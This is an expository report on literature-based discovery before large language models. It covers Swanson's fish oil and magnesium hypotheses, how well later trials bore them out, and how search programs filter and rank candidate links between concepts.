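# Literature-based discovery before large language models: predicting hidden links between biomedical concepts, and the limits of the method

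## What is literature-based discovery, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Literature-based discovery (LBD) is the search of published papers for a connection that several of them together suggest but none of them states. The founding case dates from 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed medical papers reporting abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease, a disorder in which cold shuts off circulation to the fingers and toes. Papers in a separate field reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous. Swanson connected the two findings, which nobody had done in print, and proposed that fish oil might help these patients. Two years later, medical researchers reported the first clinical trial to show a benefit.

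Swanson was not a physician and ran no experiment. He thought scientists gave credit only for discoveries made in the physical world and treated their journals as a graveyard of old results. He instead saw the literature as "a vast mosaic of undiscovered connections" (quoted in Bekhuis, 2006, *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*). LBD looks for answers that no paper contains but whose pieces lie in papers that nobody reads together. An ordinary literature search, by contrast, retrieves papers that already contain the answer, and a meta-analysis pools comparable studies of a single question.

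### Why connections go unnoticed

Swanson's explanation for why such cases should exist starts with how scientists cope with a growing literature. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, a ten-year review from 1996 that he wrote with his long-time collaborator Neil Smalheiser, describes it as repeated splitting. A scientist can follow only a small part of what is published, so scientists form specialties. When a specialty grows too big to follow, it divides, and each half acquires its own literature. The total grows by adding specialties, while each one stays about the same size, and a researcher inside any of them can feel reasonably well read.

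Connections between literatures are easy to miss because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of literatures. A literature here is the set of papers about one concept, such as migraine, and n literatures form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A hundred literatures make 4,950 pairs, a thousand make 499,500, and ten thousand make just under 50 million. A tenfold growth in literatures therefore brings roughly a hundredfold growth in pairs that might hold a connection, while the scientific workforce grows more or less in step with the literatures. A thousand literatures also make about 166 million combinations of three. Swanson and Smalheiser concluded that the main problem with the "information explosion" might be less the quantity of papers than the far greater number of unnoticed connections among them.

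The formula correctly counts possible pairs of literatures, but nearly all of those pairs are worthless. If each specialty had useful ties to only five others, useful pairs would grow no faster than the number of literatures. For useful pairs to grow faster than that, their share of all pairs must shrink more slowly than the number of literatures grows. Swanson and Smalheiser called the growth in connections incalculable and did not estimate the useful share. The formula therefore gives only an upper limit on useful connections, and evidence that any exist has to come from actual finds. By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had described seven, a tiny number beside 50 million possible pairs, though very few people had done the work.

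### Undiscovered public knowledge

Swanson was looking for what he called undiscovered public knowledge, meaning knowledge whose parts are all in print but which nobody has put together. The term has since broadened slightly. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and two other researchers who build LBD tools also apply it to an article in an obscure journal that no living person has read, and to a hypothesis in one article that another article happens to test without anyone knowing of both. Most LBD software, though, was designed to find scattered pieces of knowledge that could be combined, as in the fish oil example.

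People usually think of knowledge as something a person has, so the phrase is close to a contradiction, because nobody has the knowledge it describes. Swanson resolved this using an idea from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Three Worlds*, a lecture at the University of Michigan, Popper (1978) divided reality into physical things (world 1), mental states (world 2) and the products of human minds, such as theories, plays and symphonies (world 3). A printed copy of *Hamlet* belongs to world 1, while the play itself, which is the same in every edition, belongs to world 3. Popper made a similar distinction between subjective knowledge, which consists of somebody's thoughts and expectations, and objective knowledge, which is the content of theories that people have put into words. That content is roughly what a translator tries to keep constant from one language to another.

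The part of Popper's argument that matters most for LBD is his reason for treating this content as more than people's thoughts. He pointed out that special relativity has logical consequences that Einstein did not think of when he worked the theory out in 1905, and it may have others that nobody will ever think of. Einstein derived the equation relating mass and energy only after he had written the first paper, and Popper supposes that it surprised him. If a theory can have consequences that nobody has thought of, it cannot be identical with anyone's thinking about it. People can explore it, much as they explore a mountain, and be surprised by what they find.

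Swanson applied this idea to journal articles. Two papers whose authors have never heard of each other can together have consequences nobody has drawn, just as a single theory can. But Popper's examples are valid deductions, so their conclusions must be true if their premises are. The fish oil inference could be wrong even if its premises are true, because the viscous blood might be a side effect of Raynaud's disease, in which case thinning it would not help the patient. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that they combined two literatures to draw attention to an association worth investigating, and they expressly did not claim to prove it. Strictly speaking, then, the undiscovered connection is a hypothesis with some published support, and it becomes knowledge when somebody tests it.

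Popper's distinction also settled the practical question of how to show that a connection was new. Swanson and Smalheiser granted that there is no way to find out whether an idea has ever occurred to someone, so they asked only whether any printed evidence showed that someone had already made the connection. A literature search can answer that question, but the printed record omits a good deal. If a doctor tried fish oil, saw no effect and never wrote it up, a search would find no sign that anyone had thought of it.

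### Complementary and noninteractive literatures

Swanson looked for pairs of literatures that were complementary but noninteractive. Two literatures are complementary if together they yield useful information that is not apparent in either alone. They are noninteractive if neither cites the other and no other papers cite them together.

Citation patterns can be used to test the second property. For fish oil and Raynaud's disease, a researcher can first check whether any paper on one topic cites a paper on the other. The researcher can then look for other papers that cite at least one paper from each set. This is called co-citation, and it is a sign that at least one author has read work from both literatures. If both searches find nothing, or almost nothing (Swanson and Smalheiser allowed for pairs that authors had "seldom" cited together), then possibly nobody has considered the two literatures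 together. The searches can't establish this for certain, because people read and discuss plenty of work that they never cite.

Complementarity and isolation are not much use without each other. Most pairs of literatures that don't cite each other are unrelated, and if two complementary literatures cite each other freely, somebody has probably seen the connection already. But isolation turned out to be less essential than the early theory suggested. In two of the seven finds, the literatures were already linked. For example, researchers had reported that estrogen replacement therapy is associated with a lower incidence of Alzheimer's disease, and Swanson and Smalheiser added possible explanations that nobody had investigated, among them estrogen's antioxidant activity.

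The two properties also differ in how far a machine can check them. A computer can count citations, but recognising that two bodies of findings fit together took, in Swanson and Smalheiser's words, "a high level of subject expertise". They designed their software to prompt a human reader, who would make the judgement.

### The ABC model

The pattern behind the fish oil case became known as the ABC model. If some papers link A to B and others link B to C, an unreported link between A and C is worth examining. In this report, C is the problem, often a disease, B is the linking concept, and A is the possible answer, often a substance. In the fish oil case, Raynaud's disease is C, blood viscosity is B and fish oil is A. Swanson and Smalheiser used the letters this way in 1996, but many later papers swap A and C, including the OECD essay by Smalheiser and colleagues, where the search starts from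 a problem called A. This report converts the letters in such papers to match the 1996 usage.

The A concept can also be a possible harm rather than a remedy. For another of the seven finds, Swanson and Smalheiser looked at the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin, which earlier studies had suggested might protect against Alzheimer's disease. One of the B concepts they found suggested instead that the drug might worsen patients' cognitive problems, and they warned neurologists about this risk.

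There are two ways to use the model:

- Open discovery starts from C alone and searches for unknown A concepts by way of B. A researcher who asks what might help Raynaud's disease, with no candidate in mind, is doing open discovery, also called one-node search.
- Closed discovery starts from a given pair, A and C, and searches for the B concepts that could connect them. A researcher who already suspects fish oil and wants to know how it might work is doing closed discovery, also called two-node search.

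Smalheiser and colleagues describe the number of A–B–C chains in the literature as astronomical, and they define the task of LBD as filtering out all but the few that are new, plausible, non-trivial and interesting enough for a scientist to want to pursue. Of these criteria, only novelty can be checked by anything close to a lookup. *Rediscovering Don Swanson* (2017), a review by Smalheiser, also lists searches that don't use the ABC model, such as looking for analogies or for research questions that scientists dropped too early. But most of the programs of the next four decades used some version of the model.

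### The databases: MEDLINE, MeSH and UMLS

LBD developed in biomedicine largely because the field had MEDLINE, a database of references to papers in medicine and the life sciences, usually with abstracts. The US National Library of Medicine maintains MEDLINE, which is the online successor to a system that dates from 1964. It makes up most of PubMed, the free search service that most biomedical researchers use. Swanson and Smalheiser had 8 million records to work with in 1996. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *MEDLINE Milestone* (2022) reported the addition of the 30 millionth record, and the library's *MEDLINE Overview* now gives the total as more than 31 million.

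Each record also carries Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), terms from a fixed list that describe what the paper is about. A paper on "heart attack" and one on "myocardial infarction" get the same heading, so a program has fewer problems with synonyms. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) goes further and merges many medical vocabularies into one dictionary of concepts. According to the National Library of Medicine, the first 2026 release draws on 195 vocabularies and has about 3.53 million concepts with 18.06 million names, or roughly five names per concept. The UMLS also sorts its concepts into semantic types. Migraine is a "disease or syndrome", so a program looking for remedies can discard every candidate A of that type and keep the substances. Programs need a filter like this because 3.53 million concepts make about 6.2 trillion pairs.

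None of these resources defines when a paper *links* two concepts. The simplest criterion, and for a long time the usual one, was co-occurrence: the appearance of two terms in the same title, abstract or index record, whatever the paper reports about them. A trial in which magnesium relieved migraine and a trial in which it had no effect each count as one co-occurrence of magnesium and migraine. Swanson reasoned from A *influencing* B and B *influencing* C, whereas co-occurrence shows only that some records mention A with B and others mention B with C. This is a much weaker premise, but a computer can apply it to millions of records without understanding them.

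### From 1986 to 2023

By October 2021 the field had produced 1,928 publications, by Smalheiser and colleagues' count. Its main stages, some of which overlap, were these:

- 1986–1990: Swanson published the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, then one between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and a third between the amino acid arginine and a growth factor.
- 1991–1997: Swanson turned his way of searching into a systematic procedure, and he and Smalheiser built it into a program called Arrowsmith.
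- 1996: Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay published what Bekhuis presents as the first replication by outsiders, using word statistics from abstracts where Swanson had used titles.
- 2000–2005: programs such as BITOLA, DAD and Manjal replaced plain words with MeSH headings and UMLS concepts.
- Around 2010: SemBT and similar programs worked from semantic predications, which are statements extracted from sentences, such as "fish oil INHIBITS platelet aggregation".
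- Later 2010s: researchers increasingly treated concepts as points in a network and LBD as link prediction, the task of estimating which unconnected points ought to be connected.
- 2019: Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the company it keeps, to suggest new thermoelectric materials from the materials science literature.
- 2021: a group searching for existing drugs to use against COVID-19 applied neural networks to a graph of biomedical concepts.
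- 2023: the first systems built on large language models took in a description of a research problem and wrote out an idea in sentences, where earlier programs had returned a pair of concepts.

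## How did Swanson find his first links, and did medicine bear them out?

Swanson found the fish oil connection by accident, as he and Smalheiser said in 1997, according to *Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science* (Aamot, 2014). The ABC pattern came out of the same accident. *Linking literatures* (Garfield, 1994) gives a tidier account, in which Swanson designed the search from the start to find a cure for Raynaud's disease. In this version, he saw that the subheading "blood" was important in the Raynaud's literature, looked for things that influence these patients' blood abnormalities, and arrived at fish oil. He then used the Science Citation Index, which Garfield's company published, to check that nothing already linked the two subjects.

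Swanson probably took all of these steps at some point. But if the idea came first, the orderly search is a reconstruction of how someone could have found it, and the fish oil case can't count as the method's first success. The magnesium case, which came next, is a better test because Swanson went looking for it.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Swanson did the work in 1985, when the literatures on Raynaud's and fish oil were both small. *Découverte de connaissances dans les bases de données bibliographiques* (Pierret, Dolfi and colleagues, 2005) describes a later reconstruction that used only records from before November 1985 and found 1,246 with Raynaud's in the title or abstract and 463 on fish oil. Swanson used a narrower set for Raynaud's, the 560 documents from 1983 to 1985, according to *Using Latent Semantic Indexing for Literature Based Discovery* (Gordon and Dumais, 1998). A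 patient reader could get through the titles of all 1,709 records in the reconstruction in a day or two, but nobody could read every literature in MEDLINE to find out that fish oil was the one to compare with Raynaud's.

The argument itself rested on 25 articles about what fish oil does to the blood and 34 about how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. Three bridges joined them:

- Blood viscosity: high in Raynaud's patients, lowered by fish oil.
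- Platelet aggregation: platelets are the cell fragments that clump together to form clots. They clump too readily in Raynaud's patients, and fish oil inhibits the clumping.
- Vascular reactivity: this is how strongly blood vessels narrow or widen in response to a stimulus. In Raynaud's disease the vessels of the fingers clamp shut in the cold, and the fatty acids in fish oil favour widening.

In each case fish oil has the opposite effect to the disease, and the inference depends on that. If fish oil thickened the blood, the two literatures would still share the same term, but the sensible advice to patients would be to avoid fish oil.

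The three bridges overlap, so they are not three separate reasons to believe the hypothesis. Thick blood and clumping platelets both slow the flow through a finger, and the same fatty acids act on the platelets and on the vessel walls. A 1981 paper listed by Pierret and colleagues dealt with the effects of cod liver oil on both platelets and vessel walls.

The two fields were also closer than the usual account suggests. *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon* (1985) describes a double-blind trial of a different oil that also supplies essential fatty acids. Patients who took it rated their attacks as less severe and their hands as less cold, although measured hand temperature and blood flow did not change. Blood tests showed some effect on platelets, so Raynaud's researchers had already tried an oil that acts on platelets before Swanson's paper appeared. Nobody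 had proposed fish oil in print, so Swanson's claim to novelty stands. But a search for papers that mention both fish oil and Raynaud's would miss this trial, so finding none is weak evidence of how far specialists were from the idea.

Swanson later relaxed the requirement that the two literatures have nothing in common. In the opening chapter of Bruza and Weeber's *Literature-based Discovery* (2008), he called complete separation an idealisation. If only a few papers mention both A and C, he wrote, a searcher can read each one and judge whether it makes a meaningful connection. This check would still have missed the evening primrose trial, which is not among the papers that mention both.

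### The Albany trial

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College ran the trial that made the case famous. They presented it in 1988 and published it in full as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They expected a benefit partly because omega-3 fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond when tissue is short of blood, a mechanism close to Swanson's third bridge.

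Thirty-two patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive oil placebo. The fish oil supplied about 6.6 grams of omega-3 fatty acids a day. After 12 weeks, everyone took olive oil for the final five weeks. The researchers measured blood flow and blood pressure in the fingers at room temperature and in water baths as cold as 10 °C, and timed how long circulation in a finger took to stop.

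In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. This is a change within one group, and the comparison with olive oil is less clear-cut. It also depends on whether patients had primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, or secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma. Among primary patients who had reacted to the cold at the start, five of 11 on fish oil no longer did so at the six- or 12-week visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. DiGiacomo and colleagues give a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, a common choice for samples this small, gives about 0.16, so chance is still a reasonable explanation. The evidence was stronger for finger blood pressure in the coldest bath, which in primary patients was 32 mm Hg higher with fish oil than with olive oil (p = 0.02).

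DiGiacomo and colleagues concluded that fish oil helps patients with primary Raynaud's but not those with the secondary form. The claim about primary disease is a fair reading of a small positive trial, but there is very little evidence for the claim about secondary disease. At least 20 of the 32 patients had primary disease, so at most 12 had the secondary form, and they were divided between two groups. A comparison that small could easily miss a useful effect.

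Even primary patients who lasted longer in a laboratory water bath would not necessarily have fewer attacks in winter. A positive result supports the link from A to C, but it does not show which of Swanson's bridges, if any, explains that link.

Swanson announced the result in a letter to an information science journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (1989). He cited the conference abstract and did not distinguish between primary and secondary disease. He made the fairly modest claim that pairs of literatures like these are *potential* sources of new knowledge, and one good example is enough to support that. The University of Chicago went further in its obituary, *Don R. Swanson, information science pioneer, 1924-2012* (2012), writing that a trial had "validated the use of fish oil for patients with Raynaud's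 disease". Aamot likewise treats the hypothesis as experimentally confirmed.

The later medical evidence is not strong enough to show that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's phenomenon. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon* (2009) is a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, three of them on essential fatty acids. It found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements. Most of the trials were negative, of poor quality and from before 1990, so the result doesn't show that fish oil is ineffective either. Twenty years after the Albany trial, answering the question still required a well-designed trial.

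Trials in intermittent claudication, which is leg pain on walking caused by narrowed arteries, give a reason to be careful with the viscosity bridge in particular. *Nutritional Interventions for Patients with Intermittent Claudication* reports that fish oil changed blood viscosity favourably in older studies, but that results for walking ability have been mixed to null. In one trial, 80 patients took either 4.4 grams of fish oil a day or a placebo for a month, and arteries widened no better in the fish oil group (p = 0.86). Fish oil could still work in Raynaud's, which is a different disease. But the argument that thinner blood improves circulation applies at least as naturally to the legs, where it has mostly failed to predict patients' outcomes.

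### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson searched for the magnesium connection on purpose. He used existing retrieval tools, and according to Aamot he had to read hundreds of papers. By 1988 he had found eleven indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium.

The clearest connection between magnesium and migraine is spreading depression, a wave of electrical disturbance that moves slowly across the surface of the brain and briefly silences the nerve cells behind it. Papers on magnesium reported that it can inhibit spreading depression, and papers on migraine suggested that spreading depression plays a part in attacks. A person short of magnesium would then have less protection against spreading depression. Epilepsy is another connection. Researchers had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, and others had associated epilepsy with migraine. Garfield also mentions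 vascular tone and, more surprisingly, type A personality.

These connections vary widely in strength. Spreading depression offers a mechanism, with a direction at each step. The epilepsy connection relies on an animal model followed by an association, and many things associated with epilepsy have nothing to do with migraine. The two connections are probably not independent, because seizures and spreading depression both depend on how excitable the cortex is. If magnesium makes the cortex less excitable, that one effect could account for both. The eleven connections therefore provide fewer than eleven independent pieces of evidence, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

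In his 2008 chapter, Swanson credits the biomedical researcher A. R. Gardner-Medwin with reaching migraine by this kind of chain in 1981. Gardner-Medwin connected neuroglia (the brain's supporting cells) to potassium, potassium to spreading depression, and spreading depression to migraine, and pointed out that a computer search would find many papers on each of the three links but hardly any on neuroglia and migraine together. This is the ABC model with an extra step, published five years before Swanson's first paper. Other researchers did little with the conclusion. Gardner-Medwin's article had about 100 citations by April 2007, mostly in work on spreading depression, but Swanson found only six MEDLINE papers on both neuroglia and migraine.

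Magnesium did much better. By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser, citing a 1993 article by Swanson, could point to more than 12 research groups with supporting results. Garfield, relying on the same article, had put the number at eight or more. Magnesium's advantage may have been largely practical. It is cheap, simple to take and well tolerated, and *Role of magnesium in the pathogenesis and treatment of migraine* (2009) gives these as reasons for studying it as a treatment. Any headache clinic could try it on patients, whereas Gardner-Medwin's idea didn't include a treatment to prescribe.

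The count of 12 groups includes some that reported that migraine patients lacked magnesium, either throughout the body or locally, and others that reported that patients improved when they took it. *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989), an example of the first kind, used magnetic resonance to measure magnesium in living patients' brains and found low levels during attacks. That fits Swanson's hypothesis, but a measurement taken during an attack can't show whether the shortage caused the attack or came with it. The count also includes only favourable reports, and it is hard to say how impressive 12 is without knowing how many groups looked and found nothing.

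Placebo-controlled trials are better evidence, and two from 1996 had conflicting results. Peikert and colleagues gave 81 patients magnesium or a placebo for 12 weeks. Over the last four weeks, attack frequency was down 41.6% from the start of the trial in the magnesium group and 15.8% in the placebo group. Pfaffenrath and colleagues tried a different magnesium compound in 69 patients and found no advantage over placebo. In 2012 the American Academy of Neurology and the American Headache Society rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine, one level below the treatments with the strongest evidence.

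Magnesium is now a recognised option for migraine, though the evidence for it is modest and somewhat inconsistent. Fish oil is much less established for Raynaud's. Swanson's main link between magnesium and migraine has also lasted. *Magnesium in headache* (2011) still lists the promotion of spreading depression among the ways magnesium deficiency contributes to migraine. We can't tell from this how much Swanson's article influenced later work. Several groups published on magnesium and migraine within a few years of him, and some may never have heard of an argument by an information scientist.

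### The seven examples

For each of Swanson and Smalheiser's seven finds, the table gives one bridge and the follow-up they had reported by 1996. Most of the finds had several bridges.

| Year | A and C | One of the bridges | Follow-up reported by 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Fish oil and Raynaud's disease | Fish oil lowers blood viscosity, which is high in patients | One positive clinical trial |
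| 1988 | Magnesium deficiency and migraine | Magnesium inhibits spreading depression | Favourable results from more than 12 groups |
| 1990 | Arginine and somatomedin C, a growth factor | Arginine releases growth hormone, which raises somatomedin C | A proposal for a clinical trial |
| 1994 | Dietary magnesium and neurologic disease | Magnesium in the body helps regulate excitotoxicity, the damage nerve cells suffer from overstimulation | None |
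| 1995 | Indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease | The drug may interfere with acetylcholine, a chemical messenger important for memory | None |
| 1995 | Estrogen and Alzheimer's disease | Estrogen has antioxidant activity | None |
| 1996 | Phospholipases (a family of enzymes) and sleep | Certain immune-system substances promote sleep and also stimulate the enzymes | None |

The two Alzheimer's examples started from literatures that were already connected, and the fourth example is close to the second, since magnesium is the A concept in both and migraine is a neurologic condition. It is therefore generous to count seven separate discoveries of the original kind. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote in their summary that medical researchers had corroborated the hypotheses "in several cases", but they give clinical results for only two in their case-by-case account.

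Later trials in dementia were discouraging. In 1995 the case for estrogen rested on observational studies. The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study then tested hormone therapy in a randomised trial of 4,532 women aged 65 and over. In 2003 its researchers reported 40 cases of probable dementia among women who took estrogen with progestin and 21 among those given a placebo. The result may not apply to women who start treatment earlier, but it removed much of the reason to think estrogen protects the ageing brain.

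Swanson and Smalheiser had only proposed explanations for estrogen's supposed benefit, and the trial was evidence against the benefit itself. The mechanism they proposed may still be sound, since estrogen does have antioxidant activity and oxidative damage may well matter in Alzheimer's disease. This is an awkward case for the ABC model because it shows that a search can find a plausible mechanism for an effect that doesn't exist, perhaps easily when there are enough papers to choose from.

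In the largest prevention trial of anti-inflammatory drugs, about 2,500 older people with a family history of Alzheimer's disease were given naproxen, celecoxib or a placebo, and neither drug showed a protective effect. The result is evidence against the hope that anti-inflammatory drugs in general protect the brain, but the trial did not test indomethacin, the drug Swanson and Smalheiser warned about.

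### How much weight the cases can bear

Swanson had both Raynaud's disease and migraine. He may have chosen a third subject for similarly personal reasons. He was an avid runner who completed a half-marathon at 80, according to the University of Chicago, and in 2006 he published an argument that overtraining may contribute to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in athletes. His personal stake could not have biased the Albany results, which came from other people, and it probably made him a better searcher, since someone who has a disease has a reason to keep reading about it and a feel for which findings matter. But his subjects were not a representative sample of medical problems, and a user with less interest in the disease might well give up sooner.

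Nobody knows how many searches led nowhere. Swanson wrote in Bruza and Weeber's volume that small-scale trial and error involves "many dead ends and a few promising paths", but he didn't say how many. The method was remarkably productive if two well-received hypotheses came out of ten serious attempts, but if they came out of several hundred, it mostly created work for the reader. The published record is compatible with either, because it consists of the finds he thought worth writing up.

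Smalheiser and his colleague Vetle Torvik, in the next chapter of the same book, argue against judging a prediction by whether anyone tests it, because testing depends on funding, facilities and other people's priorities, and most hypotheses in science turn out to be wrong anyway. This is a fair defence of the five examples that had no clinical results by 1996. But if they are right, the two with results can't serve as a track record either, since they too were tested for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the prediction. Swanson preferred to count a find as at least partly successful once it led to a hypothesis paper in a peer-reviewed journal. Nearly all of the seven meet that standard. But a referee for such a paper can judge only whether the argument is plausible and new, and the estrogen case shows that this guarantees little.

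Swanson also found his first three links before he had software of his own. He used MEDLINE and the citation indexes to list papers, then found the links by reading them. The two links with the best medical support, which later developers adopted as their standard test problems, are therefore evidence of what a well-motivated reader could do with a library database.

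## How does a program search for an answer nobody has named?

Swanson found the magnesium connection by starting from migraine and reading until a possible remedy turned up. Programs for open discovery take over the collecting and counting in that job and leave most of the reading to the user. They differ in their details, but nearly all of them follow the same steps:

1. Collect the C literature, meaning every record on the problem.
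2. Extract B terms, which are the words, phrases or subject headings that appear in those records.
3. Filter out B terms that are unlikely to lead anywhere.
4. Search the database for each remaining B term.
5. Collect candidate A terms from these B literatures, and filter them too.
6. Delete any candidate that papers already mention together with C.
7. Rank the rest, so that the user can start reading at the top.

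### A small example

Suppose a database holds one million records, and 200 of them deal with a certain muscle disorder. (The disorder and all the counts in this example are invented.) A program might extract these six terms, among many others, from the 200 records:

| Term | Records with the disorder | Records in the whole database | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 160 | 500,000 | Removes it, because it is on a list of uninformative words |
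| Norway | 12 | 3,000 | Removes it, because it is a place |
| Inflammation | 40 | 20,000 | Keeps it |
| Muscle spasm | 30 | 4,000 | Keeps it |
| Potassium loss | 10 | 5,000 | Keeps it |
| A newly described ion channel | 2 | 100 | Removes it, because it appears in fewer than three records |

A term that had nothing to do with the disorder would still turn up in a few of the 200 records by chance. For muscle spasm the expected number is 200 × 4,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.8 records, and the actual number is 30. For the ion channel the expected number is 0.02 and the actual number is 2. The ion channel therefore has the strongest association in the table relative to chance. It is also the newest clue, but the program's cut-off discards it. The cut-off is still reasonable, because two records could easily be a pair of papers from one laboratory.

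The program next searches for the three surviving B terms and finds five candidates: physiotherapy, quinine, cortisone, taurine and strychnine. The user has asked for substances only, so the program removes physiotherapy, although it would be sensible to try. It also removes quinine as already reported, because 15 records mention it together with the disorder. Cortisone, taurine and strychnine remain to be ranked.

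Real searches are far bigger. If 300 B terms pass the filters and each leads to 500 candidate A terms, the search produces 150,000 pairs of a B term and an A term. Many pairs share the same A term, but each is a separate argument that somebody would have to check. At one minute per pair, this would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A chain with one more link, like Gardner-Medwin's path from neuroglia to migraine, would multiply the total by 500 again, to 75 million.

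### What the filters throw away

The oldest filter is the stop list, a list of words for the program to ignore. Most stop lists contain a few hundred words such as "the" and "of". Swanson and Smalheiser's program Arrowsmith had a list of about 5,000 words in 1996, which later grew to 9,500. Swanson, Smalheiser and Torvik, in *Ranking Indirect Connections in Literature-Based Discovery*, explain that they picked the words by judgement from the B terms of a few hundred past searches. A word that was unhelpful in those searches could still matter in the next one, and the user would never know the program had removed it. Because of this risk, they tested the program with an independent list of 365 words instead of the long list.

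They also made a stop list of 4,900 MeSH headings to exclude from the search. It covers places, categories of people, diagnostic and therapeutic techniques, and any heading with more than 100,000 records or more than 14 subcategories. Headings that broad rarely make a specific connection. But the size limit also removes some of the most heavily studied subjects in medicine, and the search would miss a connection that runs through a technique such as dialysis.

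Filters by semantic type have a similar problem. Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, point out that selecting too few of the UMLS's 127 types removes valid associations, while selecting too many lets in too much noise. A user who allowed only bodily functions as B terms would keep the link between magnesium and migraine through spreading depression, but lose the one through type A personality. Losing that link might not matter much, but the user has to choose the types before seeing what the filter removes.

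Some programs drop any term shorter than three characters, including "Mg", the symbol for magnesium. In *Literature-Based Discovery by Lexical Statistics* (1999), Lindsay and Gordon counted 215 mentions of magnesium in the literature on calcium channel blockers, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs, and 129 of those mentions were "Mg" or formulas containing it.

A program can often find a good answer even if its filters wrongly discard some useful B terms, because a good answer usually has more than one link to the problem. Suppose the filters discard 40% of useful B terms. A remedy with a single link then has a 40% chance of being missed, but one with three independent links is missed only if the filters discard all three, which has a probability of 0.4³, or about 6%. Swanson's eleven magnesium connections were not independent, but they gave a program several chances to find magnesium.

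A mistake with an A term is final, and the riskiest step is the one that deletes candidates already reported with C. Lindsay and Gordon found seven records before 1989 that mentioned both magnesium and migraine. A program that required zero such records would have deleted magnesium, the best supported of Swanson's finds. The same check can let old ideas through as new. In a 1998 study of Raynaud's disease, Gordon and Dumais got two drugs, methyldopa and captopril, that seemed never to have appeared with the disease, although researchers had already studied both as treatments for it. The program had matched each drug's name together with "ad", an indexing code for administration and dosage, and no paper on Raynaud's had that exact combination.

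### Ranking formulas

The lower half of the table below scores the three candidates from the example in five common ways to show how much depends on the formula. All the scores except the number of linking terms use only the 4,000 records on muscle spasm.

| | Cortisone | Taurine | Strychnine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the whole database | 5,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Records shared with inflammation | 900 | 0 | 0 |
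| Records shared with potassium loss | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Records shared with muscle spasm | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Number of linking terms | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Frequency weighted by rarity | 27.6 | 32.0 | 17.6 |
| Mutual information | −0.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Support | 12 records | 8 records | 4 records |
| Confidence | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The number of linking terms is the number of B terms that a candidate shares with the problem. Cortisone has the most, with three. But one of the three is muscle spasm, and by chance cortisone would appear in about 5,000 × 4,000 / 1,000,000 = 20 of the muscle spasm records. It appears in only 12, so the method counts muscle spasm as a link even though the two terms occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated.

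Frequency weighted by rarity, usually written tf × idf, multiplies the number of times a term appears in a literature by log(N/n), where N is the number of records in the database and n is the number that contain the term. Assuming one mention per record, taurine scores 8 × log₁₀(1,000,000/100) = 8 × 4 = 32. Cortisone has more mentions but a smaller multiplier, because it is common across the database, so taurine moves ahead of it.

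Mutual information compares the actual number of shared records with the number expected by chance:

log₂(N × n_AB / (n_A × n_B))

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of records containing A and B, and n_AB is the number containing both. A score of zero means that A and B appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and each additional point means they appear together twice as often relative to chance. Strychnine appears with muscle spasm 25 times as often as chance predicts, so it scores 4.6 and ranks first. But strychnine is a poison that *causes* muscle spasms. None of these formulas can distinguish a cause from a cure, because all of them are based on co-occurrence.

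Mutual information also overrates rare terms. A substance that appears in only one record in the database would score about 8 if that record was about muscle spasm, beating all three candidates. Programs that use the measure therefore need to set a minimum number of records, which brings back the problem of the ion channel.

Support and confidence come from association rule mining, a technique retailers use to find products that people buy together. The support for the rule "muscle spasm → taurine" is the number of records that contain both terms, here eight. Some programs instead give support as a share of all records. The confidence is the share of muscle spasm records that also mention taurine, 8/4,000 or 0.2%. Within one B literature, the two measures always rank candidates in the same order, because the program divides every candidate's support by the same 4,000.

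If the rule runs from taurine to muscle spasm instead, the confidence is 8/100, or 8%, and strychnine ranks first with 10%. This reversed confidence gives the same order as mutual information. Thilakaratne and colleagues list more than 30 statistical measures that LBD researchers have used, but at least some of them are similar despite their different names. For ranking candidates within one B literature, much of the choice between measures is about how strongly to favour rare terms over common ones.

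### Counting words

Arrowsmith's one-node search, which does open discovery, worked from titles. As Lindsay and Gordon describe it, the program listed the words that appeared in titles alongside "migraine", then dropped stop words and any word that appeared no more often than chance would predict. It searched for titles containing each remaining word and collected terms for possible dietary factors, deficiencies and drugs. It ranked these terms mainly by how many B topics they were linked to.

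Searching only titles keeps the lists short, and a title usually gives a paper's main subject, but the search misses connections that appear only in abstracts. Restricting the search to diet, deficiencies and drugs also made it manageable, and suited the examples Swanson had already found. A user looking for a surgical treatment would have needed different categories.

Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, instead used complete MEDLINE records, with abstracts and subject headings, and had the program count phrases as well as single words. They set out to reach fish oil from Raynaud's disease using papers from the time of Swanson's search, and succeeded. Apart from the name of the disease, "blood" was the second most frequent informative word in the Raynaud's records. They then collected the records on both Raynaud's and blood. The counts in those records led them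 to "blood viscosity", and the literature on blood viscosity led them to fish oil.

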